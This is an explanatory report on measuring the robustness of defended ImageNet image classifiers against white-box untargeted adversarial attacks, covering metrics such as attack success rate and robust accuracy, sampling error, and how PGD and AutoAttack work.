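# How well defended ImageNet classifiers withstand white-box untargeted attacks, and how average success rates hide accuracy loss

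## White-box untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Around 2013, researchers discovered that deliberately chosen pixel changes, too small for a person to notice, can make an accurate classifier return a wrong label. Others have since built classifiers that resist such changes to some degree. This report covers how to measure that resistance and how the measurements can be misleading.

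An ImageNet classifier trained in the ordinary way loses almost all its accuracy when an attacker knows everything about the model, can change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range, and counts any wrong label as a success. Under the same conditions, the best defended models still classify roughly 62 to 71% of images correctly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a network called Swin-L at 62.3%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a much larger model, trained on web-scale data, that reached about 71% and beat the previous record by 11.4 percentage points.

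### The dataset and the score

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual object-recognition competition that began in 2010 and made ImageNet the common benchmark. The version relevant here has 1,000 classes, about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images. The organisers withheld the labels for the official test set, so researchers mostly test on the validation images.

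Robustness research usually scores models by top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's best guess matches the dataset's label. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) explains that the ImageNet competition mainly used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which counts a prediction as wrong only if the correct label is not among the model's five best guesses.

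Attacking 50,000 images takes a lot of computing, so many evaluations use a sample. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses 5,000 images, and the figures that Reznik and colleagues list come from 1,000. With 1,000 images, a score near 62% has a sampling uncertainty of about three percentage points either way, so a lead of a point or two over a score from a different set of images means very little.

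### What counts as an adversarial example

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual definition. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, an altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example if it lies within some small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, called the perturbation budget, and the model mislabels it. The definition assumes that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows, so $y$ is still the correct label. Many papers, but not all, also require that the model labelled the original $x$ correctly, and this difference matters when comparing their numbers.

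The standard ImageNet test measures distance with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is simply the largest change to any single value:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \frac{4}{255}$$

A digital photograph stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. (The formula rescales them to run from 0 to 1.) A budget of 4/255 lets an attacker change each number by up to four steps, about 1.6% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. The attacker can change all the numbers at once, each in its own direction, and a picture at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Even with whole steps only, there are up to $9^{150{,}528}$ possible versions of each photograph.

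An evaluator cannot check every allowed perturbation of an image. They can only search for one that fools the model, and a failed search does not prove that none exists. Robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the model still labels correctly under the attacks tried, is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy in the worst case.

The attack budget $\epsilon$ strongly affects the result. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), a small undefended model's accuracy fell from 77.6% on unaltered images to 55.4%, 24.6%, 10.2% and 1.0% as the budget grew. A robustness score is therefore almost meaningless without its $\epsilon$. Older ImageNet work sometimes used 16/255 or more, and 8/255 is the convention on CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images. By 2022, untargeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 4/255 were the most common ImageNet setup, according to *Revisiting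 adapters with adversarial training* (2022).

The test is narrow, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. Real attackers have no reason to stay within an $\ell_\infty$ limit. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which attackers cropped, masked or blurred images to evade detection, without any sophisticated computation. The test is still useful for finding weak models, because a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. But a model that passes may still fail against other attacks.

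Reznik and colleagues give a good example of the second possibility. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices about half the time, as random guessing would, on the pictures made to have it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of other people matched an individual's choice about 85% of the time.

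### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its weights. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient, which measures how the model's output changes with each pixel value, and use it to push all the values in the most damaging direction.

A query-based black-box attacker can only submit pictures and see the model's output, which may be scores for every class or just the top label. By comparing the outputs for slightly different pictures, the attacker can estimate what a white-box attacker computes directly, but this takes many queries. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues did not consider more than 100,000 queries unusual; according to NIST's 2025 report, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. A transferred attack needs no queries to compute the perturbation. The attacker computes it on another model, the surrogate,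 and tries the result on the target, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, put this knowledge in order. Anyone who has the weights can work out the scores, and anyone who has the scores can read off the label, so each level includes the one below it. They also compiled published results on undefended ImageNet models:

- One attack that saw only labels pushed the error rate to 99.5%.
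- Attacks with full access to the weights reached between 95.6% and 100%.
- The most successful transferred attack averaged 93.5%, though another managed only 19.1%.

The underlying papers used different perturbation budgets and norms, so the order of that list means little. But an attacker can clearly fool an undefended model while knowing very little about it. White-box attacks are a more informative test when the model has some defence.

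A white-box attacker needs the model's weights, which are often public. RobustBench's software loads a defended model with one line of code, and anyone who deploys that model unchanged gives every attacker white-box access to it. NIST notes that organisations increasingly use pre-trained models, either directly or after adapting them. Attackers can also steal private weights, or use queries to recover information about a model's weights or architecture, which NIST calls model extraction.

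Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, object that the white-box setting is unrealistic for most deployed systems, because companies guard their weights closely and can limit queries, which leaves transferred attacks as the main threat. This is probably right about commercial practice. But their own experiments, with nine attacks and 181 models, suggest that secrecy is fragile protection, because an attacker who learns only whether the target has a defence can pick the better surrogate. Against undefended ImageNet models, undefended surrogates lowered the target's accuracy by about 25 percentage points more than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended models, defended surrogates did better, but by only 1.7 points.

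Evaluators assume the attacker has full knowledge of the system, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, but Carlini and colleagues ask that it be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract through queries. The weights of a large network are poorly suited to being such a secret because they are expensive to retrain and queries can partly reveal them.

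A fully informed attacker could find any damaging picture that a poorly informed attacker finds within the same budget. A model that withstands the best possible white-box attack therefore also withstands attacks made with less information, but withstanding those does not guarantee that it withstands a white-box attack. A badly run white-box attack does not give the same assurance, since it can miss pictures that a black-box attack finds.

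The white-box assumption is useful even to someone who expects no attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. A search that uses everything known about the model is much more likely to find rare failures.

### Any wrong label will do

*Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) shows a photograph of a golden retriever that a network labels correctly, next to an altered copy that the same network labels a cabbage butterfly. This was a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ in advance and succeeds only if the model $f$ outputs that label for the altered image $x'$, so that $f(x') = t$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs anything other than the correct label $y$, so that $f(x') \neq y$.

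Every targeted success is automatically an untargeted one. With 1,000 classes, the untargeted attacker has 999 acceptable outcomes where the targeted attacker has one. Untargeted attacks are therefore easier to carry out, and a defence that survives them has passed the harder test. (In practice an attacker may still do best by aiming at many particular labels in turn and keeping whatever works.)

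*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reports a targeted attack on a defended ImageNet model at the large budget of 16/255. The model gave the attacker's chosen label for 98.6% of images, the correct label for 0.6%, and some other wrong label for the remaining 0.8%. The targeted success rate counts that last 0.8% as failed attacks, so it understates the model's error rate. The gap is tiny here because the defence had collapsed, but it could be much larger for a sturdier model.

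How similar the classes are matters more than how many there are. Making a model mistake a golden retriever for a Labrador is far easier than making it mistake one for a butterfly, which requires overcoming nearly everything the model has learned about what dogs look like. CIFAR-10 has one dog class, while ImageNet has 130 canine classes, according to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021). Many dog photographs in ImageNet are therefore close to a wrong label even before an attack.

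Ozbulak and colleagues collected 289,244 adversarial examples that had transferred from one undefended model to another, and checked which classes they were assigned to. Of those made from canine pictures, 84.6% were classified as another canine class, whereas wrong labels picked at random from the other 999 classes would have given about 13%. For bird pictures, 71.4% were classified as another bird class. The pattern is weaker for smaller groups such as hoofed mammals, where more than half of the examples were classified outside the group.

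If most successful attacks swap one breed of dog for another, they may do little harm, and a high error rate may make the model look worse than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) make this point in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, using the example of a German shepherd classified as a Doberman, and therefore used targeted attacks in their ImageNet experiments. Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether such a mistake should count as much as a misread road sign.

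Mistaking one dog breed for another probably shouldn't count as heavily as mistaking a dog for a butterfly, and the 38% figure should not be read as the share of dogs mistaken for butterflies. But the advice to use targeted attacks was meant for people trying to show that an attack is strong. Athalye and colleagues say in the same passage that defenders have the harder task of arguing robustness to untargeted attacks, and Engstrom and colleagues point out that the recommendation therefore does not extend to showing that a defence is secure. Top-1 accuracy also counts a confused breed as an error on unaltered pictures, so the comparison before and after the attack at least applies the same rule to both.

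It is unclear how far the breed figures apply to defended models, because they come from transferred attacks on undefended models with a budget of 38/255, more than nine times the standard 4/255. A white-box attack at the standard budget might produce an even larger share of near misses, since it can change the image less, but these data are not enough to tell.

### Kinds of defence

Adversarial training generates new attacks on the training images at each step and trains the model to classify the attacked images correctly. Input transformation, or purification, alters each image before classification to try to remove the perturbation. Detection methods check images for signs of tampering and reject suspicious ones. Certified methods prove, for a given image, that no change within a stated size limit can alter the predicted label.

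A proof of robustness covers only the images it has been run on, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum estimate that using a model with such proofs takes several orders of magnitude more computation. Adversarial training has become the most widely studied and benchmarked approach, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counts 30 adversarially trained models on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard. NIST also considers it one of the most promising directions, but warns that researchers across the field have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attacks, and that stronger attacks have then broken them.

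## From attack success rate to accuracy lost

Papers on adversarial examples often report an attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. Someone deciding whether to use a defended model needs to know the share of all images it will still classify correctly under attack. Readers can easily calculate this from the success rate, but only if they also know the model's clean accuracy, its accuracy on unaltered images.

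Four measurements are enough to work out nearly every figure that these papers report. Each is a share of the same set of test images:

- $c$ is the clean accuracy of the defended model.
- $r$ is the robust accuracy of the defended model.
- $u$ is the clean accuracy of an undefended model.
- $v$ is the undefended model's accuracy under attack.

The evaluator has to attack each model separately to get $r$ and $v$. Reusing perturbations computed on the undefended model would test the defended one only against a transferred attack, which would usually make $r$ too high.

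| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | $(c-r)/c$ | Share of the model's correct answers that the attack destroys |
| Total error under attack | $1-r$ | Share of all images that the model gets wrong under attack |
| Loss under attack | $c-r$ | Accuracy that the attack takes from the defended model |
| Gain from the defence | $r-v$ | Advantage over the undefended model when someone attacks both |
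| Loss against undefended clean accuracy | $u-r$ | Shortfall from what an ordinary model scores on ordinary pictures |

If $s$ is the success rate, the robust accuracy is $r = c(1-s)$, so readers can calculate it when a paper gives only $c$ and $s$. The formula assumes that an image the model already mislabels counts as lost, whatever the attack does to it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) counts it that way, because it requires a correct label under every allowed perturbation, including no change at all. So $r$ can never be higher than $c$.

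### A worked case

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) made a defended Swin-L network by modifying an adversarially trained one. Bunzel lists the defended network at 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. On RobustBench's 5,000 images, that means 3,940 correct labels before the attack and 3,106 after it, a loss of 834.

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{3940-3106}{3940} = \frac{834}{3940} \approx 21.2\%$$

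$$\text{total error} = \frac{5000-3106}{5000} = \frac{1894}{5000} \approx 37.9\%$$

In this test, the attack succeeds 21% of the time and the model gets 38% of pictures wrong. The figures differ because the success rate leaves out the 1,060 images the model mislabelled before the attack.

When evaluating an attack, it makes sense to leave out errors the model made before the attack, which account for more than half of the 1,894. If two attacks run against the same model on the same images, $c$ is fixed, so the success rate and the robust accuracy rank the attacks identically. But when people compare models, $c$ varies too, so the two measures can rank the models differently.

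Both percentages are probably too low. Croce and colleagues list this model at 58.92% robust accuracy in the table that accompanies their software, apparently because a stronger attack broke more images. For a CIFAR-10 model with the same modification, RobustBench explicitly attributes a drop from 75.28% to 73.10% to additional attacks. Using 58.92% raises the success rate to 25.2% and the total error to 41.1%.

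### What to divide by

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, give formal definitions in which the denominator changes from one measure to the next. For $N$ test images, of which the model labels $M$ correctly before the attack, they divide:

- accuracy under attack by $N$;
- the success rate of an untargeted attack by $M$;
- the success rate of a targeted attack by $N$.

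These are reasonable choices, but they make it easy to slip. A reader who subtracts the untargeted success rate from 100% gets $r/c$, the share of correct answers that survived, and may take it for robust accuracy. For the Swin-L above, $r/c$ is 78.8%, almost 17 points more than the real robust accuracy. (By coincidence it is also the model's clean accuracy, so the mistake would make the attack look completely harmless.)

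Two neighbouring examples in the instructions for RobustBench's software use "success" in different ways. Both attack the same defended model on 50 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. In the first, an attack from the Foolbox library marks each image as a success or a failure, and the code subtracts the average success from one to get a robust accuracy of 58%. The average success was therefore 42%, which includes images the model misclassified before the attack.

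The second example runs part of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds. The model starts with 46 of the 50 images correct. One attack breaks 19 of them, leaving 27, and a later one breaks 1 more, leaving 26, or 52% of the 50. Together their success rate is 20/46, or 43.5%, by Dong and colleagues' definition. Dividing by all 50 images instead gives 40%, and the total error is 48%. The later attack ran only on images that had survived the earlier one, so breaking just 1 of 27 does not mean it is weak.

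AutoAttack skips the four images that the model got wrong at the start. This saves computing time without changing the accuracy figure, because the software still divides by 50. The result is misleading if the evaluator removes those images first and then calls the surviving share "accuracy". Every model starts at 100% on such a set, and the Swin-L in the worked example would score 78.8% under attack instead of 62.1%. If the evaluator compares several models and keeps only the images that all of them label correctly, the set probably also leans towards easy images, which raises every model's score. A clean accuracy of exactly 100% on ImageNet strongly suggests this kind of selection, because the best undefended model in Bunzel's data reaches only 91.0%.

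### Equal success rates with unequal accuracy

Suppose an attack lowers one model's accuracy from 80% to 60% and another's from 60% to 45%. The success rate is 25% in both cases (20/80 and 15/60). But the second model's final accuracy is 15 points lower than the first's, so it misclassifies 550 of 1,000 attacked pictures, while the first misclassifies 400.

The attack success rate can be lower for the less accurate model. In the RobustBench table, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has 81.48% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy, compared with 75.90% and 56.14% for a ConvNeXt-B network. MixedNUTS is more accurate on both unaltered and attacked images, yet the attack success rate is 28.2% against MixedNUTS and 26.0% against the ConvNeXt-B. The rate is higher for MixedNUTS because its accuracy falls by 22.98 percentage points under attack, while the ConvNeXt-B's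 falls by 19.76 from a lower starting point.

As an extreme example, a classifier that answers "golden retriever" for every image has an attack success rate of zero, because no perturbation can change its answer. It is right about only one image in a thousand, so its total error is 99.9% with or without an attack.

### Small gains and large losses

Measuring a defence by its gain, $r-v$, has a different problem, because $v$ is usually close to zero. For example, the accuracy of RobustBench's undefended ResNet-50 falls from 76.52% to 0.00% under attack. The gain is then just $r$, so any defence that classifies a few attacked images correctly shows an improvement.

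Take an invented example in which an attack lowers an undefended model from 76% to 0% and a defended one from 70% to 6%. A paper could truthfully report that the defence adds 6 percentage points of accuracy under attack. But the attacked model is still 70 points below what the undefended model scores on ordinary pictures. The gain and the remaining loss always add up to the damage that the attack did to the undefended model:

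$$(r-v) + (u-r) = u-v, \qquad 6 + 70 = 76$$

So the defence recovered 6 of 76 lost points, or about 8%. The 70 points still missing also split into two parts:

$$u-r = (u-c) + (c-r), \qquad 70 = 6 + 64$$

The defence lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points even without an attack, and the attack lowers it by another 64. The defence reduces the attack's success rate from 100% to 91.4%.

Relative figures are even more misleading. If the undefended model had scored 1% under attack instead of 0%, the same defence, at 6%, could be described as making the classifier "six times as accurate under attack", even though it would still get 94% of the attacked pictures wrong.

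The gain is useful for checking whether a defence does anything at all. Whether it does enough to be worth having depends partly on how common attacks are. If a share $q$ of all pictures is attacked and every mistake costs the same, the defended model gets more pictures right overall only when

$$q > \frac{u-c}{(u-c)+(r-v)}$$

In the invented example the threshold is 6/12, so the defence raises overall accuracy only if attackers tamper with more than half of the images. Real defences can have a much lower threshold. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the RobustBench table has 64.02% clean and 34.96% robust accuracy. Compared with the undefended ResNet-50, it is 12.5 points less accurate on unaltered images and 34.96 points more accurate on attacked ones, so its threshold is about 26%.

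That is still a lot of attacks, and for most applications the threshold depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary mistake. Carlini and colleagues point out that a mistake on a deliberately chosen input can matter more or less than one on a random input. If a successful attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the ResNet-50's threshold falls to about 3.5%. Carlini and colleagues also think that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very rare and their consequences mild.

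### Which undefended model?

The loss $u-r$ also depends on which undefended model supplies $u$. Bunzel variously uses a model with the same architecture as the defended one, the best published model, the median published model, and the best model available in the year the defended one appeared. For the Swin-L in the worked example, which has 62.12% robust accuracy, this choice can double the apparent loss.

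| Undefended model | Clean accuracy $u$ | Loss $u-r$ |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench's ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 14.4 points |
| Median published model | 82.60% | 20.5 points |
| Best published model | 91.00% | 28.9 points |

Measuring the loss against the ResNet-50 is especially flattering because the ResNet-50 is less accurate on clean images than the defended Swin-L. The resulting loss is smaller than the 16.7 points that the Swin-L loses from its own clean score. Bunzel's published undefended results go as low as 38.1%, so anyone who wants a weak comparison can easily find one.

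The right comparison for judging a defence as a method is with the same architecture trained on the same data without the defence. Any other comparison mixes the effect of the defence with the effect of a better or worse network. Someone choosing a model to deploy can switch architectures, so they should compare against the best undefended model they could run. This may not be CoCa, the 91.0% model, which is far larger than Swin-L. Matching by year changes very little for recent ImageNet models, because CoCa has held the record in Bunzel's data since 2022.

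The choice of baseline also matters for clean accuracy. Bunzel's average loss over 30 defended ImageNet models is 8.5 points compared with the same architecture and 17.9 points compared with the best model.

### Sampling error

All of these numbers come from a finite set of pictures, and a different set would give slightly different results. If an evaluator picks $n$ images at random, the usual 95% margin on the robust accuracy is approximately

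$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

For $r$ near 62%, this gives a margin of three points for 1,000 images, 1.3 points for 5,000, and 0.4 for the full 50,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. Dong and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images, and so did *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack.

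Reznik and colleagues give AutoAttack results on one sample of 1,000 images for 19 models that also appear in the RobustBench table. All 19 have higher robust accuracy on this smaller sample than in RobustBench, by between 0.5 and 2.8 points. Their clean accuracies are all higher too, so the 1,000 images were most likely slightly easier by chance.

The two most robust of these models also rank in a different order on the two sets of images. On the 5,000 images, a Swin-L trained with MIMIR leads another adversarially trained Swin-L by 59.68% to 59.56%, a difference of six images. On the 1,000 images, it trails by 61.4% to 62.3%, a difference of nine. Neither result is good evidence that one model is more robust than the other.

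Comparing models on the same images is much more precise than comparing them on different samples, because an easy sample raises every model's score. The precision depends on how many images only one of the two models classifies correctly. If there are 200 such images among 5,000, the margin on the difference between two similar models is about 0.6 points, compared with about 1.9 points for separate samples of 5,000. Calculating the smaller margin requires results for each image, which is a good reason to publish them.

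The same problem arises with a single model if $c$ and $r$ come from different samples. The attack's success rate against the adversarially trained Swin-L is 24.5% on RobustBench's images. Combining the model's RobustBench clean accuracy of 78.92% with its 62.3% accuracy under attack on the smaller sample would give a success rate of 21.1%, which is lower than the rate on either set.

Differences in the second decimal place matter little, even on the same test. Amini and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 78.86% for their Swin-L, while RobustBench lists 78.80%. The gap is three images in 5,000, and Croce and colleagues warn that software versions alone can cause small fluctuations.

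These margins don't account for the possibility that the attack was too weak. The two robust accuracies for that model, 62.12% and 58.92%, differ by 3.2 points, more than twice the sampling margin at 5,000 images. A weak attack always makes $r$ too high, and testing on more images narrows the sampling margin without correcting that error.

### The minimum to report

Carlini and colleagues ask for clean accuracy, the exact limits on the attacker, and the settings of every attack. Bunzel argues that papers should also report the gap to an undefended model. Combining their advice with the points above, a report on a defended classifier should give at least:

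- the norm and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, preferably with results at several budgets, because Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of two defences can change with the budget;
- the number of test images and how the evaluator chose them, including whether they removed any that the model mislabelled;
- $c$ and $r$, both as shares of all those images;
- $u$ and $v$ for a named undefended model, preferably with the same architecture and training data, on the same images;
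- the attacks behind $r$ and $v$, with their settings, such as the number of steps and restarts.

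## Running a strong attack

A weak attack makes robust accuracy look too high, so an evaluator needs the strongest attack that is practical to run. Most strong white-box attacks are refinements of projected gradient descent (PGD).

### Projected gradient descent

PGD needs a number that measures how badly the model is doing on a picture. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. A network first computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each of the $K$ classes. It then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss $L$ depends on the probability of the correct label $y$:

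$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y$$

The loss is about 0.01 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, and about 4.6 when it gives it 1%. Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights. PGD leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the picture. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

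The attack works as follows:

1. Random start: add a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to every pixel value.
2. Gradient: compute how the loss would change with each pixel value. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.
3. Sign step: move every value by the same small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Projection: if a value is now more than $\epsilon$ from the original, bring it back to the edge of the allowed range.
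5. Clipping: if a value is now outside the range of valid pixels, set it to the nearest valid one.

The attacker repeats everything after the random start, often 100 times. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, one round is

$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(x + \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)) - x\big)\Big)$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ rounds, and $\mathrm{clip}_{[a,b]}$ replaces anything below $a$ with $a$ and anything above $b$ with $b$.

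With a budget of 4/255, the red value of 120 from the earlier example must stay between 116 and 124. In this example, the step is 2 on the same 0–255 scale, and the random start moves the value to 121.5.

| Round | Value before | Direction that raises the loss | After the sign step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121.5 | up | 123.5 | 123.5 |
| 2 | 123.5 | up | 125.5 | 124 |
| 3 | 124 | down | 122 | 122 |

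Clipping changes nothing here. If a value started at 253, the budget alone would let it rise to 257, but clipping would stop it at 255.

This projection is simple because an $\ell_\infty$ bound limits the change to each value separately. An $\ell_2$ bound limits the perturbation's overall length (the square root of the sum of its squared values), so *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the whole perturbation when it is too long.

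The separate limits also explain the sign step. If $g_i$ is the gradient for value $i$, a small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. When each $\delta_i$ can be anything up to $\epsilon$ in size, this sum is largest if every value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, which is given by the sign of $g_i$. This includes values with tiny gradients, because moving them doesn't limit how far the others can move, and their small effects add up in a picture with 150,528 values.

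PGD's ancestor, the fast gradient sign method, does this once:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))\big)$$

A single large step would be the best possible attack if the loss rose in a straight line. In a real network, the gradient changes along the way. In the table, for example, the harmful direction for the red value reversed in the third round. A single step cannot adjust to these changes, so it misses many errors that PGD finds.

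### Where plain PGD goes wrong

PGD uses a fixed step size. Large steps cross the allowed range quickly but keep overshooting, while small steps may never get far from the start. With $\alpha = \epsilon/100$, a hundred steps can move a value by at most $\epsilon$, half the width of its range. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, describes runs of 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes on models for small images. The loss tended to level off early, below the value that an adaptive step size eventually reached, and the best fixed step size varied from model to model. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength.

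Cross-entropy causes two further problems. Its gradient with respect to the picture is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

If the model gives the correct label a probability $p_y$ close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the terms are close to zero. The sign step works with any nonzero gradient, however small, but computers store numbers with limited precision, and a small enough gradient rounds to exactly zero. Zero has no sign, so the pixel value doesn't change.

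A model can get into this state without being any more robust, since multiplying all its logits by a large constant changes no prediction but pushes $p_y$ towards 1. The AutoAttack paper gives the example of a CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy, whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. Cross-entropy attacks left it at 79.67% even with automatic step sizes, while the full AutoAttack set brought it down to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make plain PGD far more effective. (This is one form of gradient masking, and some other forms require an attack tailored to the defence.)

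Cross-entropy can also lead the search towards the wrong picture. It measures only the probability of the correct label, whereas the attacker needs some wrong label to overtake it. Liu and colleagues compare two altered versions of one picture in a ten-class problem:

| | Correct label | Best wrong label | Cross-entropy loss | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | right |
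| Version B | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects version A over version B because A has the higher cross-entropy, even though A fails and B succeeds. Liu and colleagues found that, for 1.5 to 3% of images on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, PGD ended at pictures like version A while another attack succeeded.

Finally, an evaluator may stop the attack too soon. A run can end at an image where every small step lowers the loss, although an image with a higher loss exists elsewhere in the allowed range. Evaluators usually address this by restarting from several random points and counting the image as misclassified if any run succeeds, though each restart adds computation. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, even PGD with automatic step sizes levelled off only after about 500 steps in total.

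### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack runs two versions of Auto-PGD, which is PGD with automatic step sizes, followed by a boundary attack and a black-box attack. The user does not have to tune it for each model.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far. The large early steps explore the allowed range, and the smaller later ones refine the best image found. Each update also includes momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement.

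One version of Auto-PGD uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss based on the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the highest logit of any wrong label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. The numerator compares the correct label's logit with $z_w$, so the loss is positive only when the model is wrong. The denominator cancels any constant that multiplies all the logits, so scaling them up no longer hides the gradient. For Liu and colleagues' two pictures, the loss is −0.36 for version A and +0.13 for version B, so the successful attack, version B, now ranks higher.

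In a rough comparison based on the AutoAttack paper, changing the loss strengthened the attack much more than automating the step size. The results are averages over 43 defended models, nearly all of them for small images. PGD with momentum and a well-chosen fixed step left 54.84% accuracy with cross-entropy. Automatic step sizes lowered this to 54.00%, and then replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered it to 48.53%.

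This does not carry over directly to ImageNet. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran 100-step PGD with both losses on 11 defended ImageNet models. The DLR loss was slightly weaker than cross-entropy on eight of them. AutoAttack's advantage on such models comes mainly from using the targeted version of the DLR loss, as explained below.

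The boundary attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, rather than the highest loss within a fixed budget. It treats the boundary between the correct class and another class as flat near the current picture, and moves towards it. The attack succeeds if its final perturbation fits within $\epsilon$.

The last part of AutoAttack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares in the image and keeps a change only if the model's output scores move closer to an error. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image. Square Attack is usually weaker than the white-box attacks on ImageNet, but it still works when gradients are useless. Croce and colleagues therefore have the software print a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other attacks.

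### Why an untargeted test includes targeted runs

Any wrong label is a success in an untargeted test, so choosing a target might seem to make the attacker's job needlessly hard. But the untargeted DLR loss pushes the picture towards whichever wrong class has the highest score at that moment. If that class is out of reach within the budget, the search can stall there even though another class was reachable. A targeted run commits to one class $t$, and a series of runs tries several. AutoAttack uses a modified loss for this:

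$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - m}$$

Here $m$ is the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits.

On one adversarially trained ImageNet model, untargeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss left 32.0% accuracy after five random restarts. The targeted version, run once for each of nine target classes, left 27.7%. Nine runs take more computation than five, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the targeted version was stronger in 35 of 36 comparisons across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

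FAB uses targets to save computation. Its untargeted version computes a separate gradient for every class at every step, which is impractical with 1,000 classes.

AutoAttack's targeted runs aim at the nine wrong classes that score highest on the unaltered image. They never target the other 990 wrong classes in ImageNet, although the cross-entropy run and Square Attack may still cause the image to be misclassified as one of them. The nine highest-scoring classes are a sensible guess, but others may be easier to reach. For a dog photograph, nine targets cannot cover all the other dogs, since ImageNet has 130 canine classes. Targeting all 999 wrong classes would take 111 times as many targeted runs.

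### The 2020 re-evaluation of published defences

The AutoAttack paper tests 49 defended models from recent papers, all of which always gave the same output for the same input. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported for all but one of the models. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The largest drop was from 64.25% to zero, for a classifier of handwritten digits.

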